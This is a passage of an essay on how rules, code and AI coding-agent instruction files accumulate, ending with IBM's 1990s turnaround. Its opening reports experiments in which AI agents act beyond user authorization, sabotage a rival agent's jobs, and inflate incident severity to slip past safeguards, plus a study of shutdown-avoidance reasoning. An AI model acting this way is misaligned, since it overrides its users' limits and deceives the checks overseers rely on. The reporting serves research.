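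In these artificial tasks, every tool could do the whole job. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also exceed their authority in more varied work. In 6,864 runs of 286 tasks based on real cases, agents did something their user had not authorized 19.2 percent of the time. More reasoning made almost no difference. The rate was 14 percent when agents consulted the user before completing the task and 22 percent when they didn't, though the tasks that prompted a question may have differed from the others. Many of the violations, such as posting a reply on a forum, had little to do with resources, so the 19.2 percent is not an estimate of how often agents take more than they need.

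### Taking resources from another agent

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested whether AI agents would interfere with each other's work. Two copies of the same model each had to prepare a software release on a shared set of machines. Each could cancel the other's jobs, but its instructions covered only its own release. Kanchi varied whether an agent's score depended on beating the other, whether a list of possible actions included interfering, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain.

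No agent interfered when the list left out that option, although the tool for it was always available. When the list included it, these were the numbers of runs with interference, out of 52:

| Score depends on | Gain stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
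| Beating the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

An agent scored on beating its neighbor gains when the neighbor fails, even if its own work doesn't improve. This happened in the experiment, where the agent that started behind never completed its own release. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competitive targets are dangerous than that agents desire resources. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs, so results for older models may overstate the problem.

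In a second test, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a place in a queue. Two safeguards blocked every attempt to interfere directly with the other agent's incident. But neither safeguard detected when an agent exaggerated how serious its own incident was to get ahead, which is the same tactic a department head uses when padding a workload report.

Tests of what models write are weaker evidence than tests of what they do. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training, using 76 prompts that invite reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown or making copies of itself. The share of answers with such reasoning rose from 25 percent to 46 percent and then fell to 12 percent, so more training doesn't always make a model write more about seeking power. But the two AI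 judges that scored the answers agreed on only 69 percent of them on average, and Alparslan and colleagues caution that a high score does not show that a model has the goal of seeking power.

These experiments can't show whether excessive claims accumulate over time, which is the question that matters most for aging organizations. They last for minutes or a few rounds, and none lets AI departments negotiate budgets year after year.

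The pooled-cost example assumes that each unit cares about its own task and not the others', that the units share the bill, and that each has a say in its own budget. It doesn't assume that the units are self-interested, so its conclusion also holds for unselfish units. A company that gives each AI agent one task and pays for all the computing centrally would meet all three conditions.

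## Why written rules pile up

Written rules also use up a shared resource, the time of everyone who has to follow them. A safety officer who adds a form does little of the work of filling it out. But rules can pile up even if each one was worth following when it was written, because organizations add rules more readily than they remove them.

The number of rules in force changes each year by the difference between births and deletions:

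*rules next year = rules this year + births − deletions*

The number of rules keeps growing as long as an organization writes more than it deletes, even if it writes fewer each year. Suppose an office has 100 rules. Its staff would write 30 new rules a year if there were none, but they write one fewer for every ten already in force, because existing rules settle many of the problems that come up. They delete 2 percent of the rules each year.

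| Year | Rules in force | Births that year | Deletions that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 171 | 13 | 3 |
| 10 | 208 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 | 238 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 247 | 5 | 5 |

The rate of new rules falls by almost three quarters while the number of rules more than doubles. The total levels off at 250. If the staff deleted 10 percent of the rules each year, the total would level off at 150. A single clear-out would have less effect. If the office dropped 50 of its 250 rules, some of the problems those rules had settled would recur, and new rules would replace half of the 50 within six years.

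### Where new rules come from

New rules usually follow an event. An employee makes an expensive mistake, and a manager writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Two departments quarrel over who approves travel, and head office settles the matter in writing. In other cases, a regulator demands a procedure.

Using methods that ecologists apply to animal populations, Schulz (1998) found that the more rules a large American research university had, the more slowly it produced new ones. This contradicts the common belief that rules breed rules because each one leaves gaps and exceptions that call for more. Schulz's explanation is that an organization with many rules handles most problems by routine, so its staff meet fewer situations that seem new and have less reason to write another rule. As in the imaginary office, though, adding rules more slowly doesn't make the rule book shorter.

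March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, used Stanford University's archives to trace the history of its written rules, from the student honor code and faculty tenure to accounting and purchasing. They suggest that rule-making depends on where people direct their attention. A shock such as a new government regulation leads the university to change some of its rules and then adjust related ones, until people turn to something else. One rule can therefore lead to another for a while without setting off endless growth. They present these ideas as speculations drawn from a single university.

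Outside rules can add to this growth. In *Do rules breed rules?*, Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2018) used archives and interviews to study Gasunie, a heavily regulated Dutch gas transport company. Rules had increased substantially at every level, from supranational law to the company's own procedures, and the interviews suggested that policymakers at these levels were jointly responsible for the excess. This is compatible with Schulz's findings, because he asked whether an organization's own rules lead it to write more.

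Evidence from European competition law challenges Schulz's finding more directly. In *The ecology of EU competition law*, Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn report that the stock of rules grew drastically, and by more than outside pressures explained. However, a stock also grows when rules are added at a steady rate and hardly any are removed, so growth alone doesn't show that existing rules lead to new ones.

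Even deregulation can create rules, because when a government replaces a detailed rule with a general duty, each firm has to write the details itself. *How deregulation can become overregulation* looks at Norwegian fish farming and coastal shipping, where the government requires firms to set up safety management systems suited to their own operations. People in both industries said that internal procedures were multiplying rapidly and that many fitted their work badly.

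Rule books can also shrink. *Weber and legal rule evolution* followed every section of a regional water law over 90 years. Several times, the law grew gradually and then shrank rapidly, and it ended with fewer sections and less text than it had at the start. Court interpretations, changes in political parties and shocks such as war contributed to the growth. Most of the added text came from revisions to existing sections, so counting sections alone would have missed much of it. Companies also revise their rules often. Osadchiy (2011), in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites research by Beck and Kieser on a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules 655 times in 18 years.

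### How obedient staff end up with bad rules

In *A Theory of Rule Development*, Ellison and Holden (2013) show how a rule book can grow, and keep its early mistakes, even if employees do exactly as they are told. In their model, a manager knows the right answer to every case but can't describe all the cases in advance. The manager can only point to a case that has already come up, tell the employee to treat similar cases the same way, and specify how similar they must be. Where no rule applies, the employee picks an answer at random.

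Suppose a store's refund requests lie on a circle numbered from 0 to 100, with similar requests close together. The store should grant those from 0 to 50 and refuse the rest. The decision matters most at 25 and 75 and hardly at all near 0 and 50. The first request falls at 40, so the manager has to build the first rule around it.

The best rule for the next request grants refunds from 15 to 65. It makes mistakes between 50 and 65, but these cost the store less than it gains between 15 and 30. The rule is therefore worth twice as much as one that covers only 30 to 50, which would never be wrong. If the first request had happened to be number 25, the manager could have written a rule that covered exactly 0 to 50, worth over 50% more than the 15 to 65 rule.

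The outcome depends on how freely the manager can change old rules. A manager who can rewrite the whole book will eventually get every case right in this simple example. A manager who can only add rules that override earlier ones might use request number 60 to refuse everything from 50 to 70. That corrects the old mistake, but the employee now has to remember a rule and an exception. Ellison and Holden expect such a book to become efficient eventually, but more slowly. If the manager can't override old rules either, the store will keep granting the wrong refunds between 50 and 65 forever. A patient manager who foresees this will write narrower rules at first, and may leave some cases without a rule until a better example appears.

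Ellison and Holden also prove that the value of a rule book eventually stabilizes, even though the book may grow forever, so late additions add very little value. In the model, a long rule book does no harm because reading it takes no effort. The model therefore explains why rules accumulate and why bad ones survive, but not the burden they impose.

### Why few rules disappear

If a rule works, the accident it prevents stops happening, and after some years the staff see only the form they have to fill in. By then, the people who remember the accident may have left, so someone who wants to delete the rule has to guess what would happen without it.

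Deleting a rule is also risky for the manager who does it. Suppose a company requires a second signature on each of its 6,000 purchases a year, and each signature takes ten minutes. The rule uses 1,000 hours a year, or $50,000 at $50 an hour. Without it, the company would lose $100,000 on a bad purchase about once every ten years, or $10,000 a year on average. Dropping the rule would therefore save $40,000 a year. But hundreds of employees would each gain only a few hours and hardly notice, while everyone would know which manager had dropped the rule when the bad purchase came.

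Even managers who don't fear blame may keep too many rules because they don't know what the rules are for. Suppose a company has 100 old rules that each cost $20,000 a year to follow. Ten of them still prevent losses of $500,000 a year each and the other 90 prevent nothing, but nobody remembers which are which. A rule picked at random prevents $50,000 of losses a year on average, so a sensible manager keeps them all, and the company spends $1.8 million a year on useless rules. If finding out the purpose of each rule cost $5,000, checking all 100 would cost $500,000, which the company would recover within four months by dropping the useless ones.

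The search may never happen, because it is nobody's job. The finance office looks after the finance rules and the safety office the safety rules. Each can defend its own list, but neither sees how much of a store manager's day the two take up together. Changing a rule may also require many people to agree. In a study of UNESCO's World Heritage program between 1977 and 2004, Osadchiy found that rule changes took longer when the rule-makers came from a wider range of cultures.

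One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Anyone who wants to keep the rule then has to defend that decision. But whoever decides still needs to know what the rule is for, and a cautious manager who doesn't know will probably renew it.

### Overlooking subtraction

People may also fail to delete rules because the idea never occurs to them. *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, in Science News, describes experiments on this habit that Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues at the University of Virginia published in 2021. In one, participants saw a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner, above a figurine. They could earn a dollar by making the roof steady enough to hold a brick, but each piece they added cost 10 cents. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest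 on the layer below. Only 40 of 98 people did. When the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 did.

In another task, 94 people had to make a pattern of squares symmetrical. Of these, 73 added squares, 18 removed them, and three kept the number the same. The researchers also examined suggestions that staff, students and others had sent to a new university president. According to UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, eight suggestions proposed adding something for every one that proposed removing something.

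The Lego result suggests that many people had overlooked subtraction rather than rejected it, because a reminder changed what they did. People also subtracted less when a second task distracted them. Adams suggests that people may prefer additions partly because additions show their contribution more clearly and may earn more praise. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had to make a miniature golf hole worse also overlooked subtraction until the instructions reminded them.

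Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. FORRT's catalog of replications, in its entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, lists a successful one in which participants proposed 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, tested 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and found no preference for adding on neutral grid patterns. In the Lego task, a bias appeared only when they counted people who both added and removed bricks as adders. Swedes were more likely than Americans to subtract. The study was small, but it makes it seem less likely that the preference for adding is universal.

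People also respond to the effort involved. In the second study in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), 69 percent of people added squares to a grid when adding and removing took equally many steps, but only 40 percent did when removing took fewer. GPT-4o, an older AI model, added in about 96 percent of cases either way. It often failed to solve the problems, so this may partly reflect poor ability rather than a preference. *More is More* (2024) also found a tendency to add in most of the language models it tested, although some shortened summaries when trying to improve them.

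*People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) found a similar pattern in advice. Across eight studies, people and AI systems recommended starting something more often than stopping something. Giving advice is closer to rule-making than building with Lego is, because advisers usually don't have to carry out their own advice. None of these experiments tested an organization reviewing its rules, where staff may think of deleting a rule but not dare to.

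### What rules are good for

A shorter rule book isn't always better. Osadchiy's review of the research describes several benefits of written rules. They preserve knowledge when the people who learned it leave. They let specialists coordinate without discussing every step, and they can replace close supervision. When interests conflict, they set limits that apply to everyone. For example, a rule that a store must refund any customer with a receipt from the past 30 days protects customers the clerk dislikes and shields the clerk from accusations of favoritism.

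Rules also make an organization more reliable, since customers get the same answer from one day to the next. Osadchiy notes that, across studies, formal rules don't seem to have a significant negative effect on innovation, although critics often say they reduce it. This is an average, so rules could still harm innovation in particular firms.

The benefits of new rules may shrink as an organization ages. Osadchiy cites Walsh and Dewar's argument that young organizations mostly add formal rules to work more efficiently, while older ones add them more for political reasons. Schulz's explanation also fits the rigidity that Loderer and Waelchli describe, because the routine that slows the creation of new rules can keep an organization from noticing that it needs one.

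This explanation assumes two motives, fear of blame and the wish for credit. Its structural premises are that new rules follow events, nobody records the reasons for them, whoever writes a rule bears little of the burden, and nobody is responsible for the total. The habit of overlooking removal as an option fits neither group well, but it doesn't require self-interest. If staff cared only about the organization, a manager would drop the second signature and accept the risk of blame. The 100 rules of unknown purpose would stay, because anyone who can't tell which ones matter is right to keep them. Protecting managers from blame wouldn't help with those rules, but writing down the reason for each one would, whether the reader was a person or an AI agent.

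## Technical debt and the instruction files of AI coding agents

Software accumulates outdated code much as a rule book accumulates outdated rules, but software is easier to study because programmers' tools record every change. Many programmers now also write instruction files for AI coding agents, and the agents write some of the instructions themselves. Researchers can use these files to test whether rules still accumulate when some of those writing them have no careers to protect.

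Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts and leftovers cause later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios, when he likened releasing a first attempt at some code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up the work, provided the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the extra time they spend on the imperfect code is the interest. Suppose a programmer saves two days by copying a shop's sales-tax calculation into five places instead of writing it once. If every later change to the tax takes half a day longer, the fourth change uses up the saving, and each change after that loses another half day.

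Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of an IBM operating system, set out several laws of software evolution in a 1980 paper. According to the law of continuing change, a program in use becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. According to the law of increasing complexity, these changes make the program more complicated unless someone works to simplify it. The second law resembles the arithmetic of rule births and deletions, because complexity builds up when people simplify too little.

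A program grows much as a company's rule book does, through small fixes whose reasons people later forget. But a programmer can delete a doubtful line, run the program's automatic tests and often find out within minutes whether the line was needed. The tests cover only what someone thought to check, but if something fails later, the programmer can restore the old version exactly. A company that stops requiring a second signature on purchases may not learn what the signature was preventing until ten years later, after it has lost money.

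An instruction file is a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that tells an AI coding agent how to work in a project. The agent reads it at the start of each session because it remembers nothing from the last one. Programmers can restore an old version of the file, but they can't easily test a single instruction, because an agent doesn't do the same thing every time. If an instruction prevents a mistake that would otherwise happen in one task out of 200, a team that removes it and tries 50 tasks has a 78 percent chance of never seeing the mistake.

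### How instruction files grow

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 code repositories. Most of the files had been revised more than once, usually to add something. Of 100 revisions the researchers read closely, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, started from the same list of repositories but tracked each instruction from the revision that added it to the one that removed it, yielding 247,694 instruction lifetimes in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226 percent on average, but some very fast-growing files pull this figure up. The median file grew by only about 19 percent. About 64 percent of the repositories with more than one version gained instructions, and 27 percent lost them.

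Wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as revisions that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2 percent of all removals. In 52 files with enough history before and after a rewrite, the median file lost 73 percent of its instructions. It then grew by 4.8 percent per revision, compared with 2.8 percent before. The percentage rose partly because the file was now much shorter. The file added fewer instructions after the rewrite than before it. For every 100 instructions it had just before the rewrite, it gained about 21 in the previous ten revisions and about 12 in the next ten.

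Excluding rewrites, people and agents deleted old instructions less often than new ones. The opposite would be expected if instructions mostly disappeared because the project had moved on. Chakrabarti's explanation is that an editor must know why an instruction is there to delete it safely, and that this knowledge fades. This is supported by the finding that an instruction's author deleted it 1.33 times as often as other people did.

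Testing can't fully replace that knowledge. Two instructions might guard against the same mistake, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both does. The median file had 39 instructions, so a team could have to test 2³⁹ versions of it, or about 550 billion, to rule out every such combination.

### Why some instructions may never go

Let *h(a)* be the chance that someone deletes an instruction at its *a*-th revision. The instruction's chance of lasting through *n* revisions is then

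*(1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(n))*

If *h* is always 3 percent, this product shrinks towards zero, so every instruction is eventually removed. A file that gains five instructions per revision stops growing at about 167 instructions, because removing 3 percent of them offsets the five added.

Chakrabarti assumes instead that the chance of still knowing an instruction's purpose shrinks by the same proportion at every revision:

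*h(a) = s · e^(−ba)*

*s* is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and *b* is the rate of forgetting. The estimates are 0.072 for *s* and 0.222 for *b*, so half of the remaining knowledge disappears about every three revisions. The chance of deletion is 5.8 percent at the first revision, 2.4 percent at the fifth and 0.8 percent at the tenth. Over infinitely many revisions, these chances add up to only about 0.29, so the probability that an instruction survives them all levels off at about 0.745 instead of falling to zero. Nearly three quarters of all instructions therefore stay forever, and the file grows without limit even if people keep adding instructions at the same rate.

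| Revisions | Instructions if the chance of deletion stays at 3% | Instructions if the chance falls with age |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 80 |
| 100 | 159 | 378 |
| 400 | 167 | 1,496 |

The prediction of endless growth leaves out wholesale rewrites, which remove most instructions in practice. It also depends on the shape of the curve. Chakrabarti tried another curve, on which the chance of deletion falls more slowly with age and every instruction would eventually be deleted. It fits the data worse, but few files have a long enough history to show the difference clearly. Useful instructions might also simply outlive useless ones, which would make deletions rarer with age even if nobody forgot anything. A model of this kind fitted poorly in Chakrabarti's main analysis but came much closer in a second one. The endless growth is therefore less certain than the fall in deletions. Still, longer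 files gained slightly more instructions per revision than shorter ones, whereas Schulz found that a university with more rules wrote new ones more slowly.

### AI maintainers working alone

People and agents both edit the files in these repositories, so the field data can't show what agents would do by themselves. To test this, Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the editing. One copy of the model followed a file of instructions to answer simple writing requests. Each request had two or three hidden requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. After every round, a program checked two requirements and described any failure only vaguely, for example by reporting that the response had the wrong number of sentences. A second copy, with no memory of earlier rounds, then added or deleted instructions.

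In one version, this maintainer attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that had prompted it, a guess at the requirement behind it, and what would prove the guess wrong. Later maintainers read the comments, but the copy doing the writing never saw them.

The experiment ran for 51 rounds on 184 sets of requirements. Files without comments ended up 211.3 percent longer than the instructions from which Chakrabarti had taken the requirements, while files with comments ended up only 1.4 percent longer. The files were tiny, averaging 6.6 instructions without comments and 2.2 with them. Both kinds met 44 percent of the requirements, compared with about 86 percent for the original instructions, so the comments kept the files short but didn't help the maintainers discover the requirements.

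The content of the comments mattered a great deal. In a shorter test, files with free-form notes about strategy ended up almost as long as files with no comments. A company that wrote "for safety reasons" beside each of its rules would probably gain as little.

Chakrabarti also tried stronger models as maintainers, for 15 rounds each:

| Maintainer | Excess length without comments | Excess length with comments | Requirements met without comments | Requirements met with comments |
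|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +68% | −3% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +207% | +18% | 39% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +572% | +221% | 45% | 54% |

Stronger models wrote longer files. Comments removed the most instructions from Opus 5's files, but those files were still about three times as long as the originals. Some of the extra instructions may have been useful, since Opus 5 also met the most requirements. Language models tend to add rather than remove, which may have contributed to the growth, but this can't explain why comments made such a difference.

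### Code that agents keep extending

Agents also leave clutter in the programs they write. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI models build 36 programs in stages, with 196 checkpoints in all. One program began as a tool for searching Python files, and later stages added other programming languages and more complicated searches. At each stage the agent saw only the new requirements and its own earlier code. An agent that had built its first version around Python therefore had a lot to rewrite at the second stage.

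The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) The complexity of each function is

*number of separate paths through the function · √(lines of code)*

Erosion is the share of the total that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function scores 200 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 0.5.

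Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded one function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven settings, although a shared function could have handled them. No agent completed any of the 36 programs, and the most successful model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8 percent of checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories written mostly by people. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in these repositories, 53 percent of which became more eroded over time. The difference was smaller for duplicated and needlessly long code, which increased in 75.5 percent of agent runs and 68 percent of the human repositories. The agents' code also seemed to decay about five times as fast, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Each checkpoint adds a substantial feature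 to a small, new program, while the researchers sampled up to 30 revisions of any size from each repository's history.

Erosion also seems to be a form of technical debt that adds little to the cost of later work. It had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint, and a correlation of only 0.17 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines predicted cost much better, with a correlation of 0.50. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first stage and the last, but a larger program would be more expensive to extend even if it were tidy.

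Asking for cleaner code lowered erosion but mostly didn't slow its growth. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human repositories, but the model passed only 9.2 percent of checkpoints. GPT 5.4 was the only model whose code improved from start to finish under this prompt.

Newer models did not always write tidier code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so current levels may be quite different.

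Errors that agents leave in their code do more obvious damage. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80 percent when each task started from the project's own code, but at most 38 percent when they had to build on their own earlier work. They kept adding new features successfully but failed to repair what they had broken, so later tasks started from a worse program. The models tested date from early 2026 or before.

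Results may be better where people review the agents' work. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites research by Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural flaws after Java projects adopted agents.

### Do long instruction files do harm?

A growing instruction file is a sign of decay only if it makes agents' work worse or more expensive. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that instruction files generally didn't help agents complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20 percent on average. The agents followed the instructions well, so unnecessary ones probably create extra work. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. When agents failed, it was mostly because they lacked skill, which more information about the project could not fix. However,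 Lulla and colleagues, cited by Chakrabarti, associated instruction files with faster runs and less output.

These comparisons show whether having a file helps, but not whether a long file is worse than a short one. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested length directly, using files of 25 to 500 lines. The agents had to follow one simple instruction, to begin every function with a particular comment. Length made no detectable difference, although agents omitted the comment more often as they wrote more functions in a session. Length may matter more for harder instructions, and Chakrabarti cites tests in which models followed instructions less well when they had to satisfy many at once. So far, the evidence that instruction files grow is stronger than the evidence that their length does much harm.

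The files can also contain mistakes, but people and agents keep some kinds of content accurate. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where a project keeps its files and folders, and estimated that only about 2.2 percent were wrong. When moving code made a statement outdated, someone fixed the statement in 61 percent of cases, usually in the same revision. Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, the code already broke 33 on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. Many seem to describe how the team would like the program to be structured.

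*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft that deliberately lets its coding agent's instruction file grow. The team turns a reviewer's correction into a rule whenever the mistake could happen again elsewhere, and records the rule's source and the reason for it. In four weeks the list of behavioral rules grew from 5 to 18. None of the nine kinds of mistake the team tracked came back in its 11 recorded sessions. The team had no comparison group, and four weeks is too short to show whether anyone will use the recorded reasons to delete a rule.

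### What cheap rewriting might change

An AI agent can rewrite a file, and often a whole program, much faster than a person can. An organization could therefore clear out leftover code and instructions often, instead of working around them for years. This should work best for programs with thorough tests, because the tests record much of what the old code had to do. Instruction files usually have no comparable record. In Chakrabarti's field data, 60 percent of the new instructions that repeated an old one restored something that a rewrite had removed.

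Chakrabarti also compared four versions of 11 real instruction files. An agent attempted 37 tasks from the projects' histories with each version, and two AI judges scored how well it followed the instructions in the rewritten file. For the last version, another model read the project's history and worked out a reason for each instruction.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
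|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Old file after an AI model pruned it without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| Old file after an AI model pruned it with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

The rewrites made the files much shorter, but the agent did slightly worse with them. This comparison somewhat favors the old files, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the agent had followed at least one instruction under the old file. That selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two pruned versions, where having the reasons let the model delete more and still get better results.

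AI's ability to read old records cheaply may therefore help more than its ability to rewrite. In the earlier example, a company had 100 rules of unknown purpose, and finding out the purpose of each cost $5,000. If an agent could do it for $50 by searching old emails and minutes, checking all 100 would cost $5,000 instead of $500,000. This works only if someone wrote the reason down. A wrong guess could be dangerous, since an instruction that prevents a rare disaster looks useless almost all the time. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety instructions alone.

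Instructions can accumulate in these files without anyone acting in self-interest. Chakrabarti's AI maintainers had no pay or reputation to protect, yet without comments their files grew to three times the necessary length. This explanation assumes only one motive, which is that whoever edits the file wants to fix the latest failure. It also assumes that adding an instruction is easy, that the reason for it gets lost, and that tests can't readily show when it has become unnecessary. AI maintainers may lose the reasons faster than people do, because an agent that starts every session without memory is like a new employee every day.

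## What was removed in the turnarounds at IBM, General Motors and Microsoft

A company is harder to clear out than an instruction file, because much of what it accumulates is jobs, contracts and promises, and the people who benefit from them resist losing them. IBM, General Motors and Microsoft are among the best-known old companies that tried it and recovered. IBM cut jobs and overhead and weakened its national sales chiefs, General Motors shed old obligations in bankruptcy, and Microsoft stopped grading its staff on a curve.

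### IBM before 1993

IBM lost $2.9 billion in 1991, $5.0 billion in 1992 and $8.1 billion in 1993. Much of this was the cost of shrinking the company, such as paying people to leave and closing factories. Before those charges and some accounting changes, IBM made $2.3 billion, $1.4 billion and $9 million in the same years, according to its 1993 annual report. Mainframe prices were falling, and gross profit shrank from 50.5 percent of revenue to 38.5 percent in two years.

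IBM had built up its overhead when customers would pay extra for its machines. Business Week reported in autumn 1993 that operating expenses and research had taken 42 percent of IBM's sales in 1992, against 31 percent at its rivals. Data processing alone cost 7 percent of sales, compared with about 2 percent at other American companies, a difference of about $3 billion a year on IBM's sales of $62 billion. Jerome York, the new finance chief, found that personnel costs had fallen by $3 billion since 1990 while other expenses had risen by $7 billion. He couldn't work out why, because the costs were spread across 13 units and nobody had adapted the reporting system when IBM decentralized in 1991.

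Some dealings required 18 signatures. Even if every signer were conscientious and independently approved good proposals 95 percent of the time, all 18 would approve a good proposal only about 40 percent of the time.

IBM had been trying to fix itself for years under its chief executive, John Akers. Business Week counted $28 billion in write-offs since 1986. The workforce fell from a peak of 406,000 in 1985 (Deseret News) to about 302,000 at the end of 1992. In November 1991 Akers announced a plan to turn IBM into independent business units and cut another 20,000 jobs, but he kept the company's policy against layoffs (Los Angeles Times, 1991). *IBM Announces Details of Plan to Break Its Business* (Tech Insider) reports that Akers acknowledged many of the changes continued a reorganization from 1988. When he left, IBM still spent far more than its rivals.

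### What Gerstner changed

In April 1993 Louis Gerstner, previously head of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, became the first outsider to run IBM (Fortune, 2025). Within a month he announced that IBM would stay in one piece. Years later, while promoting a memoir, he said that his predecessor, John Akers, had created fiefdoms whose leaders were eager to run their own firms, according to eWeek. Gerstner, by then retired, had reason to tell the story that way. But in 1993, before anyone knew how the decision would turn out, Business Week had reported a similar worry that more independence would worsen IBM's turf battles, though that report also relied on Gerstner.

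In Powell's formula, lobbying increases with the number of decisions that one head office makes for its units, which would seem to be a reason for the breakup. Gerstner kept those decisions together and tried to narrow the gap between what the division heads wanted and what was best for IBM. From September 1993, the pay of the top 11 executives depended on the whole company's results instead of their own units' results. IBM planned to do the same for another 100 to 200 managers by 1995. According to IBM's 1995 proxy statement, executive officers' bonuses for 1994 depended mainly on companywide earnings and cash flow, and senior executives had a target of owning IBM stock worth two to four times their salary.

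Suppose a division head's bonus is 0.1 percent of the division's profit. A change in internal prices that brings the division $10 million and costs the other divisions $30 million adds $10,000 to the bonus. If the bonus is instead 0.01 percent of the whole company's profit, the same change reduces it by $2,000. But the division head then gets only $1,000, not $10,000, for raising the division's profit by $10 million through better work.

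In 1992 and 1993 IBM set aside $11.4 billion for about 110,000 job cuts, or roughly $100,000 each. Gerstner ordered 35,000 of these cuts, and most of the others began under Akers. IBM charged $8.9 billion for restructuring in 1993 and expected the measures to save $4 billion a year, enough to recover the charge in a little over two years. Shareholders bore part of the cost through a cut in the yearly dividend from $4.84 a share to $1.58.

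Gerstner's hardest fight was with the managers who ran IBM country by country. Each national subsidiary set its own prices and wrote its own contracts, so a multinational bank could not deal with IBM as a single company. In May 1994 Gerstner reassigned the 70,000-member sales force to teams organized by customers' industries. These teams reported to 14 industry managers and bypassed the country managers (Black, 1994, *IBM clears the way for its new world order*). The country managers had gained power over the previous decade as IBM repeatedly redrew their responsibilities, so earlier reforms had helped create the problem.

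Hans-Olaf Henkel, the head of IBM Europe, resigned that September. American analysts said he had resisted the plan, though both he and IBM denied an open clash. Gerstner chose another IBM insider to succeed him, Lucio Stanca, who had also been a country manager. A few months later, IT Jungle's *TFH Flashback* (1995) reported that Robert LaBant had lost the top sales job in North America and would be the last person to hold it.

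### How much of IBM's recovery came from the reforms

In the last quarter of 1993, IBM earned $382 million, compared with a loss of $45 million before restructuring charges a year earlier. Analysts told The Independent that the improvement came almost entirely from cutting costs. The timing supports their explanation, because IBM did not move its sales force to industry teams until the following spring and had not yet changed the pay of most of its top managers.

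IBM also had the advantage of a growing market. Its revenue from services other than maintenance rose by about 32 percent in both 1992 and 1993, so the business that would later drive its growth was already expanding before Gerstner's reforms could have had much effect. Keeping the company whole may have helped that business, since customers were paying IBM to make different products work together. The revenue figures don't show how much of the growth came from that decision and how much came from rising demand.

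IBM's market value rose by $146 billion between the 1993 restructuring and the end of 1998, according to its 1998 annual report. The company was worth about $25 billion at the $44 a share that Gerstner paid in August 1993. American share prices rose to about 2.7 times their 1993 level over the same period. Matching that rise would have added a little over $40 billion to IBM's value, less than a third of the actual gain. Some of the rest was probably a rebound, because IBM's shares had fallen 75 percent from their 1987 peak.

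IBM's recovery did not last indefinitely. Its revenue fell for 22 consecutive quarters between 2012 and 2017, and in 2021 it spun off a large part of its services business as Kyndryl. In 2024 IBM's revenue was $62.8 billion, almost the same as in 1993, although prices had more than doubled.

### General Motors and its old promises

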